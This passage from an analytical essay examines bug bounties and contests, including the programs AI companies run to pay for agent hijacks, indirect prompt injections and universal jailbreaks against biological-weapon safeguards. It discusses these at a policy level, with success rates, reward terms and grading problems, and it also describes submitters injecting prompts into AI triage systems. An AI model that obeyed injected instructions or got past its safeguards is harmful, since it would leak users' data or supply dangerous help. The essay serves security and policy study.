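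Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) instead raises the standard of quality and novelty that a report on the browser Firefox must meet. The Ethereum Foundation's bounty goes further and discards any report without a reproducible proof of concept. For flaws in the network's software, the proof must either run on a small test network of real Ethereum programs or take the form of a reproducible state test, which checks how the software updates the ledger. The foundation says a test of a single function isn't enough, because other parts of the network might block the attack. It addresses these instructions to AI agents as well as people, so an honest researcher's agent can reject a bad finding before anyone else has to read it.

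Requiring strict proof hinders false reports much more than true ones, since no amount of extra computing will produce a working exploit for a flaw that doesn't exist. But a person or machine still has to run the proof and check whether it relies on unrealistic conditions, such as an impossible starting account balance.

### Charging for a report

The Ethereum Foundation also charges a small fee in ether. Its form accepts a report once the sender has burned the fee, which means sending it where nobody can ever spend it. Anyone submitting a report on Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, must likewise burn 1 SOL, Solana's currency. Burning the fee matters because a sponsor who kept it would profit from attracting bad reports and rejecting good ones.

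Once someone has a possible finding, sending it pays when

*p* × *B* > *c* + *f*

*p* is the chance that the report is valid, *B* is the bounty, *c* is the cost of writing and sending the report, and *f* is the fee. If AI has reduced *c* to almost nothing, a report with a 1% chance of winning $5,000 is worth sending as long as the fee is below $50. The table gives the break-even fee for other chances and bounties.

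| Chance that the report is valid | Bounty of $500 | Bounty of $5,000 | Bounty of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $5 | $100 |
| 1% | $5 | $50 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $50 | $500 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $400 | $4,000 | $80,000 |

In a program with small rewards, a flat fee of $50 therefore stops anyone who is less than 10% sure their report is valid, but it does little to deter people who claim to have found a flaw that pays $100,000. A sponsor could instead charge 1% of the reward for the severity that the sender claims, which would also discourage exaggeration. But someone who found a real flaw with a million-dollar reward would then have to risk $10,000, which some finders don't have.

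The formula leaves out duplicates. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the sender also has to be first, so we must multiply *p* by the chance that nobody else has reported the flaw. A careful researcher might be 90% sure of a finding worth $500, in code that many people are scanning with similar tools. If the chance of being first is 10%, the report is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × $500, or $45. The researcher is better off keeping quiet than paying $50, even though the finding is probably correct.

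If the fee is small compared with the bounty, someone will probably still report the flaw, even though each finder may assume that somebody else has. Suppose 100 people have found the same valid flaw, the bounty is $1,000 and the fee is $50. By the reasoning of the *Crowdsearch* model, people will send reports until they expect only to break even, which happens at about 20 senders. The sponsor is almost certain to get a report, but 19 of the 20 senders pay $50 to submit a correct report and get nothing, and the 20 fees add up to the whole bounty. If the fee were half the bounty, only about 1.6 people would send a report on average, and there would be a 20% chance that nobody did.

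A sponsor could avoid most of this harm by refunding the fee for every valid report, including duplicates. A sender with a 1% chance of being right would still lose the fee 99 times out of 100, so a fee of $51 would remove the gain in the first example. A researcher who is right 90% of the time would lose about $5 per report on average. The sponsor could exclude anything already public to stop people from collecting refunds for flaws they had read about.

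Refunds require the sponsor to decide whether each duplicate is valid, which is part of the work the fee is meant to save. The Ethereum Foundation gives no refunds and doesn't reply to reports that lack a proof of concept or fall outside the scope. It still warns on its form of slow responses because of a large increase in reports. The increase might have been larger without the fee, so this doesn't show that the fee has failed.

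A researcher who pays to report a flaw also needs protection against a sponsor who falsely claims to have known about it. Under Immunefi's terms for Firedancer, a report is valid and eligible for a reward unless Firedancer can prove that someone had already reported the issue.

curl considered a fee and decided against it. Stenberg objected that international payments, refunds and disputed charges would create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A burned fee in cryptocurrency avoids disputed charges because nobody can reverse the payment. It suits programs whose researchers already hold cryptocurrency much better than it suits curl.

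### Letting AI read the reports

AI may make reports easier to check as well as to write. Elastic's system first identifies the realistic attacker and checks whether that person already has the access that the flaw would give. A second AI reviewer scores the report before seeing the first one's analysis, then challenges that analysis. If the report looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce the attack on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. Processing a typical report costs about $2, so the 1,390 reports of early 2026 would cost about $2,800. Checking them manually would take a senior engineer 695 to 1,390 hours.

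Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found that it agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most reports to Elastic fail, and a system that rejected every report would also agree with humans more than half the time. The figure also doesn't distinguish between accepting a bad report, which wastes an hour, and rejecting a good one, which can leave a severe flaw in place.

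In Elastic's earlier results on a sample of 300 reports, the system agreed with humans on 84% of them after five rounds of adjustment. Its precision was 68%, which presumably means that humans had accepted 68% of the reports that it accepted. With these figures, the system could have wrongly rejected about a third of the valid reports or only about an eighth, depending on how many reports were valid. If 25 of every 100 were valid, it accepted 17 of those and wrongly rejected 8. If 30 of every 100 were valid, it wrongly rejected only about 4.

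At Elastic, a person still makes the final decision on every report that reaches the system. That person can overrule a wrong recommendation but may also defer to it. Elastic identifies the wording of a report as the main source of wrong decisions by both humans and AI, and early versions of its system adopted the sender's language without checking it in over 30% of cases. A confident AI summary could similarly mislead an engineer who reads it before the report. Sponsors could measure this by inserting old valid reports that the AI has marked for rejection and counting how many the engineers accept.

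The sender of a report can also attack the AI that reads it, for example by including a prompt injection to make the AI raise the severity or approve a bounty. Elastic therefore gives the AI no power to send messages or pay anyone, and keeps the password for its HackerOne account separate from the AI. This limits the damage from a successful injection, though it could still produce a misleading recommendation.

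HackerOne lets its AI agents close clear-cut cases without a person. Lee reports that the agents handle close to 50% of the volume and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple decisions. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. That safeguard works best for researchers who know the system and are sure of their finding, but a beginner may accept the verdict.

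Even this much automation hasn't reduced the work left for people. For every 100 reports HackerOne received in a given period of 2025, it received 230 in the same period of 2026. Agents handle half of those, which leaves 115 for people, and these are the harder ones. HackerOne has also hired more staff. In October it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, so the flood hasn't yet slowed its response to the reports people label most urgent.

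### The contest platforms

In May 2026, three months after the surge began, Code4rena announced that it would wind down. AI is a plausible cause. Researchers there earned nothing for flaws that Zellic's tool V12 had also found, so they could earn less as the tool improved. A sponsor could also reasonably doubt that it was worth paying a crowd to run other tools on the same files.

But this is an inference from timing and incentives, and other explanations are possible. Code4rena depended on an owner who earned money elsewhere. The market was also shrinking, with the assets held in decentralized finance falling by more than a tenth between March and the end of October. Some of that fall may have come after the decision to close, but sponsors who expect less business have less to spend on contests, regardless of what AI can do. To separate the causes, we would need to know how many sponsors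 replaced a contest with an AI tool and how many stopped buying reviews.

On August 19, Sherlock launched Audit Engine, which puts general-purpose models, specialized AI auditors and human researchers with AI tools to work on the same frozen version of the code. An AI judging system then filters and merges their findings. Sherlock justifies the service by arguing that attackers have these tools too, and that a project which buys several of them separately has to sort through all the duplicates and false alarms. It presented Audit Engine as an addition to its contests and reported more demand than it could meet.

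The first large trial was a review of Heimdall V2, software from the blockchain company Polygon, with more than 200 participants and AI systems. Sherlock reports that AI auditors were among the best at covering the known flaws, but that no single approach came close to finding all of them. Sherlock has an interest in this result because it sells a combination of approaches, and it gives no totals, so others can't check the claim. The finding is consistent with the *Shuttle* contest, though, in which the tool missed two of the eight Highs and more than half of the Mediums.

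Audit Engine also measures how much each participant's findings overlap with the others' and how many flaws only that participant found, which contest reports leave out. When estimating what everyone missed, a sponsor could use these measurements to account for people who ran the same tool. So far the sponsor receives these results in a report about its own code. If Sherlock published them for many reviews, outsiders could test whether adding a fifth AI tool finds more severe flaws than spending the same money on one person who works differently.

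## How AI companies pay for flaws in models and agents

AI companies also pay outsiders to find three kinds of flaw in the companies' products. The most familiar is the ordinary software flaw, such as a bug in a chatbot's website that might let one customer read another's conversations. An engineer can fix it without changing the model. Companies also pay for ways to make an agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, do something harmful. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives the example of a planted instruction that makes Google's home assistant unlock a door. Finally, companies pay for failures of a model's own safeguards, chiefly universal jailbreaks. A user with a universal jailbreak could get detailed answers to a whole series of questions about making a biological weapon. That user is the attacker, whereas the user in the door example is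 the victim.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. Google would usually rather limit the misuse of such a feature than switch it off. An assistant that reads email has to read email from strangers, so its maker can make prompt injections fail more often but can't close the opening they use.

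### Posted prices for software and agents

OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000. Fortune (2023) found that most of the first payments were between $200 and $300. OpenAI has since raised the rewards several times, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Since November 2026, a critical flaw in a core product has earned a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for a well-documented report and for a researcher's standing in a loyalty program can bring the total to $172,000.

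OpenAI also applied the new prices to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. This protects people who reported just before the increase. Without such a rule, a researcher who expected prices to rise would have a reason to delay reporting a flaw.

In 2023, OpenAI asked researchers to report problems with the model's behavior through a separate form instead of its bug bounty, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI paid nothing for reports sent through the form. In March 2026, it opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some reports of such problems (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers text from an attacker that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do harm or leak sensitive information. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways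 around its account bans.

A hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, so one that worked 40% of the time would earn nothing in this category, even though an attacker who used it on 1,000 agents would hijack about 400. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program, such as those that only make the model rude or repeat what a search engine would find. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

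OpenAI's safety bug bounty program pays up to $7,500 for a report, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The company's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, and this can greatly change the researcher's reward, because a critical flaw in the security program can earn four times as much before bonuses.

Google has paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products since October 2023 and launched a separate program for them two years later. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, lists up to $20,000, plus bonuses, for a "rogue action" in a flagship product such as Search or Gmail. An attack that makes a product unlock a door would be a rogue action. Google doesn't pay for reports of hate speech or copyright-infringing text, and asks people to submit these through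 the in-product feedback channel. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes Google's explanation that its safety teams have to diagnose the model's behavior and then retrain the whole model.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the company's consumer AI assistant and sets prices by flaw type, severity and report quality. A critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code earns up to $30,000. Critical "inference manipulation", which means steering the model's response to a request, earns $8,000 for a good report and $2,000 for a poor one. A report that qualifies for several awards gets the highest one. A researcher who steers Copilot into revealing someone's data could therefore earn up to $12,000, the top price for information disclosure, if Microsoft accepts that classification. This gives researchers a reason to find out what harm a manipulation can do.

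Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the person who typed them, leaks of Copilot's hidden instructions, and cases where the model only appears to run code. Beginners may mistake the last of these for a real flaw, since a model can invent very convincing output. Microsoft (2025) said it grades Copilot on the same severity scale as its other online services to make rewards consistent and transparent. It also has a separate scale for flaws specific to AI.

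Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone on May 7, 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). The program covers infrastructure and code, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Products in preview or beta count as non-core for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. OpenAI, by contrast, plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features.

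Anthropic and Microsoft both limit what they pay for known weaknesses. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, and it warns that it will probably close reports of flaws the fix would cover as duplicates. Microsoft makes a similar exception for patterns of flaws it is already trying to mitigate. Researchers at least learn about Anthropic's exception before they start work, which is better than finding out afterwards that the sponsor already knew about the flaw.

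### Universal jailbreaks by application

OpenAI and Anthropic buy universal jailbreaks only from people they have accepted, and only for dangerous subjects. In its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts.

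OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak but reduced the list to five questions. A universal jailbreak must work on every question, so a shorter list can make the prize easier to win. For example, a prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would pass a ten-question test 11% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time. The five questions may have been harder, though, so the later round wasn't necessarily easier.

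In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. In its announcement, OpenAI no longer limits the reward to the first finder, but it doesn't promise to pay a second finder. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Participants try to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current filters. It sets the reward using an internal rubric that grades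 how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Researchers can't check their grades against the rubric, but publishing it might show attackers which details matter.

The table lists the terms of these programs and of the open competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. "Not stated" means the company's announcement or policy doesn't give the term.

| Program | In scope | Who may enter | Top reward | How severity is set | Duplicates | Secrecy and published results |
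|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Software flaws | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Medium, high, critical, exceptional | Credit for the first report (2023 terms) | Bugcrowd's standard terms (2024); public records of some flaws |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evaded account controls | Public | $7,500 | Plausible and material harm; hijacks must work half the time | Not stated | Not stated |
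| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Set questions; partial awards at OpenAI's discretion | Not stated; earlier rounds paid the first finder | Non-disclosure agreement; publication not stated |
| Anthropic security | Software flaws | Public, except people under sanctions | Not stated | Core or non-core product; no scale stated | First reproducible report; one bounty per underlying issue | Secret until Anthropic agrees in writing; publication of totals not stated |
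| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Internal rubric | Pays only for novel jailbreaks | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix; Anthropic may publish the data |
| Google AI | Rogue actions, data theft, other abuse | Public | $30,000 with bonuses | Type of harm and importance of the product | First report | Some totals published |
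| Microsoft Copilot | Software flaws, manipulated responses that harm others | Public from age 14, with exceptions such as recent staff | $30,000, more at Microsoft's discretion | Published scales, flaw type and report quality | First eligible report; possible extra for new information | Secret until fixed, exploit details for 30 days more; total payouts published |
| Gray Swan arenas | Harmful actions by agents | Public | Share of a pool, $171,800 in the largest 2025 contest | List of forbidden behaviors | Organizers remove identical attacks from the published count of one contest | Overall results and a small sample of attacks published |

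Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, also take the bounty away from anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for fixing the flaw. Researchers who disagree with a grade may ask for one review within 30 days, and Microsoft decides the outcome.

### What the bounties have produced

Google has published one of the few figures on how often reports lead to changes. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) counts over 140 reports on generative AI products in about a year. Roughly one in six, or about 23, led a product team to add a mitigation. The paper doesn't separately count reports of real weaknesses that Google chose not to address. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws, according to SQ Magazine.

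eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions in its security program's first two years, or about nine a month. OpenAI (2025) also publishes entries in the public list of software vulnerabilities for technical flaws that outsiders report. Outsiders can learn something about the security program from these entries, but nothing about OpenAI's searches for jailbreaks. When OpenAI extended the biology program in July, it didn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. Microsoft (2025) paid researchers $17 million in a year, but that total covers all its products, so it shows little about payments for AI flaws.

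In its first jailbreak bounty program, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and let participants attack safeguards it hadn't yet released. Anthropic reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions past a prototype of its classifiers. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. Participants averaged about 16 hours each, so many probably gave up early, as people do when a prize looks out of reach.

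Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for eight days in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The longer, closed test had suggested that the prototype was very hard to beat, but a larger crowd beat the public version within days. The two tests used different versions and tasks, so the size of the crowd may not explain the difference.

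HackerOne credits the challenge with helping Anthropic strengthen the classifiers, and Anthropic has since built a new generation. Anthropic found that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A universal jailbreak could still exist at that average rate, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Anthropic ran another closed round in 2025 on an updated version it had not yet deployed publicly, before moving to its ongoing program.

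### Arenas for attacking agents

Gray Swan runs its competitions on a website it calls an arena. Anyone can try to make an AI agent break its rules, and the site shows at once whether the attempt worked. In March and April 2025 it held a month-long contest with money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the agents had simulated tools and that the organizers hid which company's model was behind each one. Prizes from the $171,800 pool went to the people with the most successful attacks, the fastest and the first. Experts from the UK and US institutes served as judges, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

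Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks, a success rate of about 3.4%. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000. The pool paid an average of $2.77 per break, a tiny fraction of what a smart contract researcher earns for a serious flaw. But a break isn't equivalent to a flaw, because many of the 62,000 must have been the same idea applied to another model or task. The contest had 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviors, and the 968 combinations averaged 64 breaks each.

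Late in 2025, Gray Swan held a contest solely on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. To spread effort evenly across the models, the organizers ordered each participant's list of models so that the default was effectively random.

| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Indirect injection contest, late 2025 |
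|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Forbidden behaviors | 44 | 37 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 chats |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |

The models, tasks and counting rules all changed between the two contests, so the similar success rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks on the same model and behavior before counting. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, with three exceptions, to make the comparison fairer to models that lack it. Customers often leave reasoning on, so the rates may not match what an attacker would achieve against a product.

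Outsiders can inspect only a small part of what the crowd found. Dziemian and colleagues released the testing environment and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. These were about 1% of all the successes, chosen because they had failed against every closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models, and the UK and US institutes received everything. The published results don't show which attacks led a company to change a model.

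After its own, smaller contest, Microsoft instead published the attacks as a dataset, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). Teams had tried to slip instructions past the defenses of a simulated email assistant. Microsoft (2025) reports that 621 people registered to compete for $10,000. Each combination of a scenario, a model and a defense formed a level, and teams scored extra points for solving a level early or solving one that few others could. Publishing attacks is much easier when the target is simulated, because there are no customers to protect.

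Gray Swan has since run the injection contest regularly, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week bounty with a large prize for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is funding it with other AI developers and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date. Testing deployed agents would remove one of the main doubts about the earlier contests, which used simulated tools.

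### Fixed rounds and standing offers

The arenas resemble audit contests most closely because they have an end date, a known total cost and prizes that depend on what other entrants achieve. Microsoft's email contest worked the same way. Anthropic's public challenge also had a fixed period, but it paid participants for reaching set goals. OpenAI's first biology rounds had a deadline too, but they were closer to a race for participants because only the first finder could win the full prize.

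The security bounties of all four companies, OpenAI's safety program and Google's AI program are standing offers at posted or discretionary prices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak programs are now standing offers too, but only to a closed group. Microsoft has also tried a mixed format for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. It paid $250 to $30,000 per flaw, as in its ordinary bounty, but only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only to participants in its live hacking event.

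Organizers mostly run these contests to measure security. NIST, the US standards agency, joined Gray Swan's competition through its AI center because such contests show how secure current systems are against real attackers. *LLMail-Inject* gives a similar reason, that researchers had seldom tested defenses against people who adapt their attacks to them. A thousand successful attacks are more useful for this than one because they let organizers compare models, and a fixed contest period leaves every model open to attack for the same length of time.

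Anthropic runs its jailbreak program continuously to keep testing safeguards already in use, to see whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. Rewarding only novel jailbreaks conflicts with the last aim, because someone who finds a known method on a forum can help Anthropic by reporting it but has no promise of payment.

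OpenAI's reason for keeping its biology program open is less specific. It says the program is part of the effort to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. The program began with GPT-5.6 as the target, and OpenAI tells accepted researchers when the target changes. Besides its bounties, OpenAI buys something closer to a private audit. In November 2026, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its own staff for a period of intensive testing, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

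## Counting, grading and paying for AI flaws: which contest rules carry over

The argument for running an AI flaw program like an audit contest rests on five premises: the target stays fixed while people search it, a judge can reproduce a reported flaw, the judge can grade its harm, the judge can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, and a fix removes the flaw. Smart contracts mostly meet all five. An AI system may meet only some, so each contest rule has to be checked against the premise it depends on.

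Two cases show where the premises hold. In the first, an office agent reads a stranger's email and follows instructions hidden in it to send the stranger a confidential file. In the second, a user finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of questions about biological weapons.

### Freezing more than the model

A company can easily keep a copy of a model unchanged for three weeks. But people attack the whole system, which also includes the model's standing instructions, its tools, its filters and the setting that controls how random its responses are.

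At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers, who were already processing reports, discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they expected. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected that setup. A sponsor should therefore list every component and setting in the scope, as an audit contest lists files. OpenAI, for example, limited its GPT-5.5 biology round to the model as it runs in one product, Codex Desktop.

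AI companies change their products often, so findings about a frozen copy may soon go out of date. For the agent, the company can address this by automatically rerunning every accepted attack on each new version. The problem is harder to solve for the jailbreak, because part of the defense is what the company does over time, such as closing the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens. A contest that promises not to ban its participants tests only the model and its filters, so the company has to test its monitoring separately.

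### One success in fifty tries

A proof of concept for a smart contract gives the same result every time. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack can work once and fail on the next try. If a method works 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and can then submit the transcript of that success. A method that works half the time would almost certainly produce such a transcript too, so the transcript barely helps a judge tell the two methods apart.

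Success rates near 5% are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. These are averages over many attacks, so a particular method may do much better or worse.

The judge can learn more by rerunning the attack. The table compares a researcher's own 50 tries with 20 fresh runs by the judge.

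| True success rate | At least 1 success in the researcher's 50 tries | At least 5 successes in 20 fresh runs | At least 10 successes in 20 fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 5% | 92% | 0.3% | Almost never |
| 25% | Almost always | 59% | 1.4% |
| 50% | Almost always | 99% | 59% |

The last column shows a difficulty with OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail a test of 20 runs about 41% of the time, so a researcher needs to know how many runs the company will make.

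Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest shows how participants' choices about what to submit affect what judges see. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. The organizers later reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed even on the model where they had first worked.

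Microsoft made reproduction easier in its email contest by fixing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so the same email should get the same response. But a researcher can change one unimportant word and get a new random result, so a fixed seed makes a lucky success repeatable without making the method reliable. Similarly, in a contest for efficient code, the submission itself determined the test inputs. Participants changed a meaningless number until they got inputs that suited them, and 19 of 400 accepted entries were produced this way. The judge should therefore choose the seeds after the researcher submits the attack.

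The best objection to requiring reproduction is that unreliable attacks can still do serious harm. A stranger can send the malicious email to many agents, and someone using a jailbreak can keep trying. With 50 independent tries at each of five questions, a method that works 5% of the time gets all five answered 67% of the time. This is a good reason to set the bar below 50%, but not to accept a single transcript, because fresh runs cost little.

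### How luck gets paid

In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study how noise affects payments when anyone can submit improvements to a shared piece of work, such as a program that trains a language model, and earn money for raising its score. Opening another account is free, and no human decides what a change is worth.

They prove that if a rule never takes money back and pays anything for real improvements, it also pays something, on average, for changes that do nothing. With normally distributed noise, a useless change can get any score a real improvement can, though high scores are rarer. The useless change will therefore sometimes score in a range that earns money. Its author never loses money for bad scores, so the average payment is above zero.

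In one of their tests, a change that only renamed a variable passed a check based on a single run in 8 of 20 tries. At $100 per unit of measured improvement, the change's author would have earned $8,480.

Under the proposed remedy, the sponsor bases the payment on fresh runs, because the runs that got a change accepted were probably luckier than average. The sponsor also charges a fee for every submission, at least equal to what a useless change earns on average. In a simulated challenge with a $20,000 budget, a person who submitted 100 useless changes earned $16,707 when the sponsor paid according to the runs that decided acceptance, and $6,172 when it paid according to fresh ones. A fee of $61.78 per submission reduced the profit to about zero. Honest participants also paid the fee, about $124 each out of average earnings of $1,005.

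The proof assumes that runs are independent with normally distributed noise, that honest people do the checking, that the price per unit of improvement is fixed, and that no submission is noisier than a limit set in advance. The noise limit is the weakest assumption because participants write the code and can affect its noise. Useless changes that were twice as noisy as planned earned $10,036 despite the fee. A fee high enough for the noisiest training programs that Zanolini and Le measured would have cost an honest participant about 84% of their average pay. The rule also doesn't cap total spending, and the simulated sponsor ran out of money in 35% to 42% of challenges.

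Each run of an attack on an AI system usually either succeeds or fails. An attack that never works earns nothing under a sensible rule. But an attack that works 5% of the time can, by luck, succeed in 5, 10 or even all 20 of the fresh runs. The same is true of any attack that works occasionally but falls below the sponsor's standard, so no test with a limited number of runs can guarantee that the sponsor won't pay for one.

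The noise limit is less of a problem here. A yes-or-no result can vary only so much, however an attacker words the prompt, and the sponsor can calculate the fee directly. Suppose a prize is $3,000 and an attack must succeed in at least 5 of 20 fresh runs. An attack that works 5% of the time passes this test 0.257% of the time, so it earns an average of $7.72 per submission before fees. An $8 fee removes the profit, even if the sponsor refunds it for accepted attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time passes 4.3% of the time, and removing its profit would take a refundable fee of about $135. The sponsor may prefer to pay for some of those attacks, since a leak that happens one time in ten is worth knowing about.

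### What replaces money at risk

The severity of an attack on the agent depends mainly on what the agent did and what access the attacker needed. Sending a payroll file to a stranger is worse than sending a lunch menu. An attack by email, which anyone can send, is worse than one that requires permission to edit the company's shared documents. A program can check whether the file left the company, but it can't determine what the file was worth. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the harmful action was marking an email as read, which mattered only because the email contained a contract deadline. The sponsor therefore has to set the value of each scenario beforehand.

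Access also includes what an attacker knows. In the injection contest, attackers could read the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers rarely know so much.

Whether the user would notice the attack can also matter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message met the contest's other conditions, chiefly hiding the attack, in only about 53% of those cases, so the contest counted 8.5% of attempts as successful. Hiding the attack matters a great deal when the user could still cancel a payment, but less when a file has leaked, because the leak can't be undone.

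A jailbreak's severity depends on its breadth, meaning how many dangerous requests it works on, and on how much the answers would help someone cause harm. Breadth is easy to count. But a jailbreak that produces accurate laboratory instructions for one question could be more dangerous than one that produces vague answers to all five, although only the latter is universal. A test of breadth therefore needs a minimum standard for each answer, and someone has to know enough biology to apply it.

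The judges at DEF CON found that whether a response was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and that something illegal or taboo in one culture could be acceptable in another. A sponsor can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing questions it would never want answered in detail, whoever asks. The grader then has to judge how complete and accurate the answer is, but not the user's motives.

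Experts can recognize a wrong answer that sounds right and put a value on kinds of harm the organizers didn't foresee, but they are slow. At DEF CON, a small panel had two days to review 200 reports, each of which McGregor and colleagues compare to a short scientific paper. The panel changed its criteria during the first day, so a report that earned money in the morning might have earned nothing in the evening.

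Experts did all the grading in OpenAI's 2025 contest for its open model gpt-oss-20b. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists scales from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight. Teams entered 207 submissions with up to five findings each, so the seven judges may have had as many as 1,035 findings to grade in about two weeks. If they added up the scores, a catastrophic but already known flaw could get 30 points (10 each for severity, breadth and reproducibility), while a new and clever trick that harmed almost nobody could get 32. A sponsor looking for severe flaws should set a minimum severity and use novelty only to rank the findings that meet it.

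Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* argues for automatic scoring, which spares researchers long waits and arguments over severity. Huntr sells automatically scored challenges, but its argument is sound when a program can observe the harmful action, and weaker when a second language model has to judge the harm. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), based on a collection of 4,281 bounty reports, finds that language models misjudge severity because of how reports describe flaws.

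Gray Swan combined the two approaches in its spring 2025 agent contest. AI judges gave an instant verdict, and participants could appeal to experts from the UK and US institutes. Appeals correct wrongly rejected attacks, but nobody appeals when the AI judge wrongly accepts one. The sponsor should therefore also have experts check a random sample of accepted attacks.

### Ten wordings and two methods

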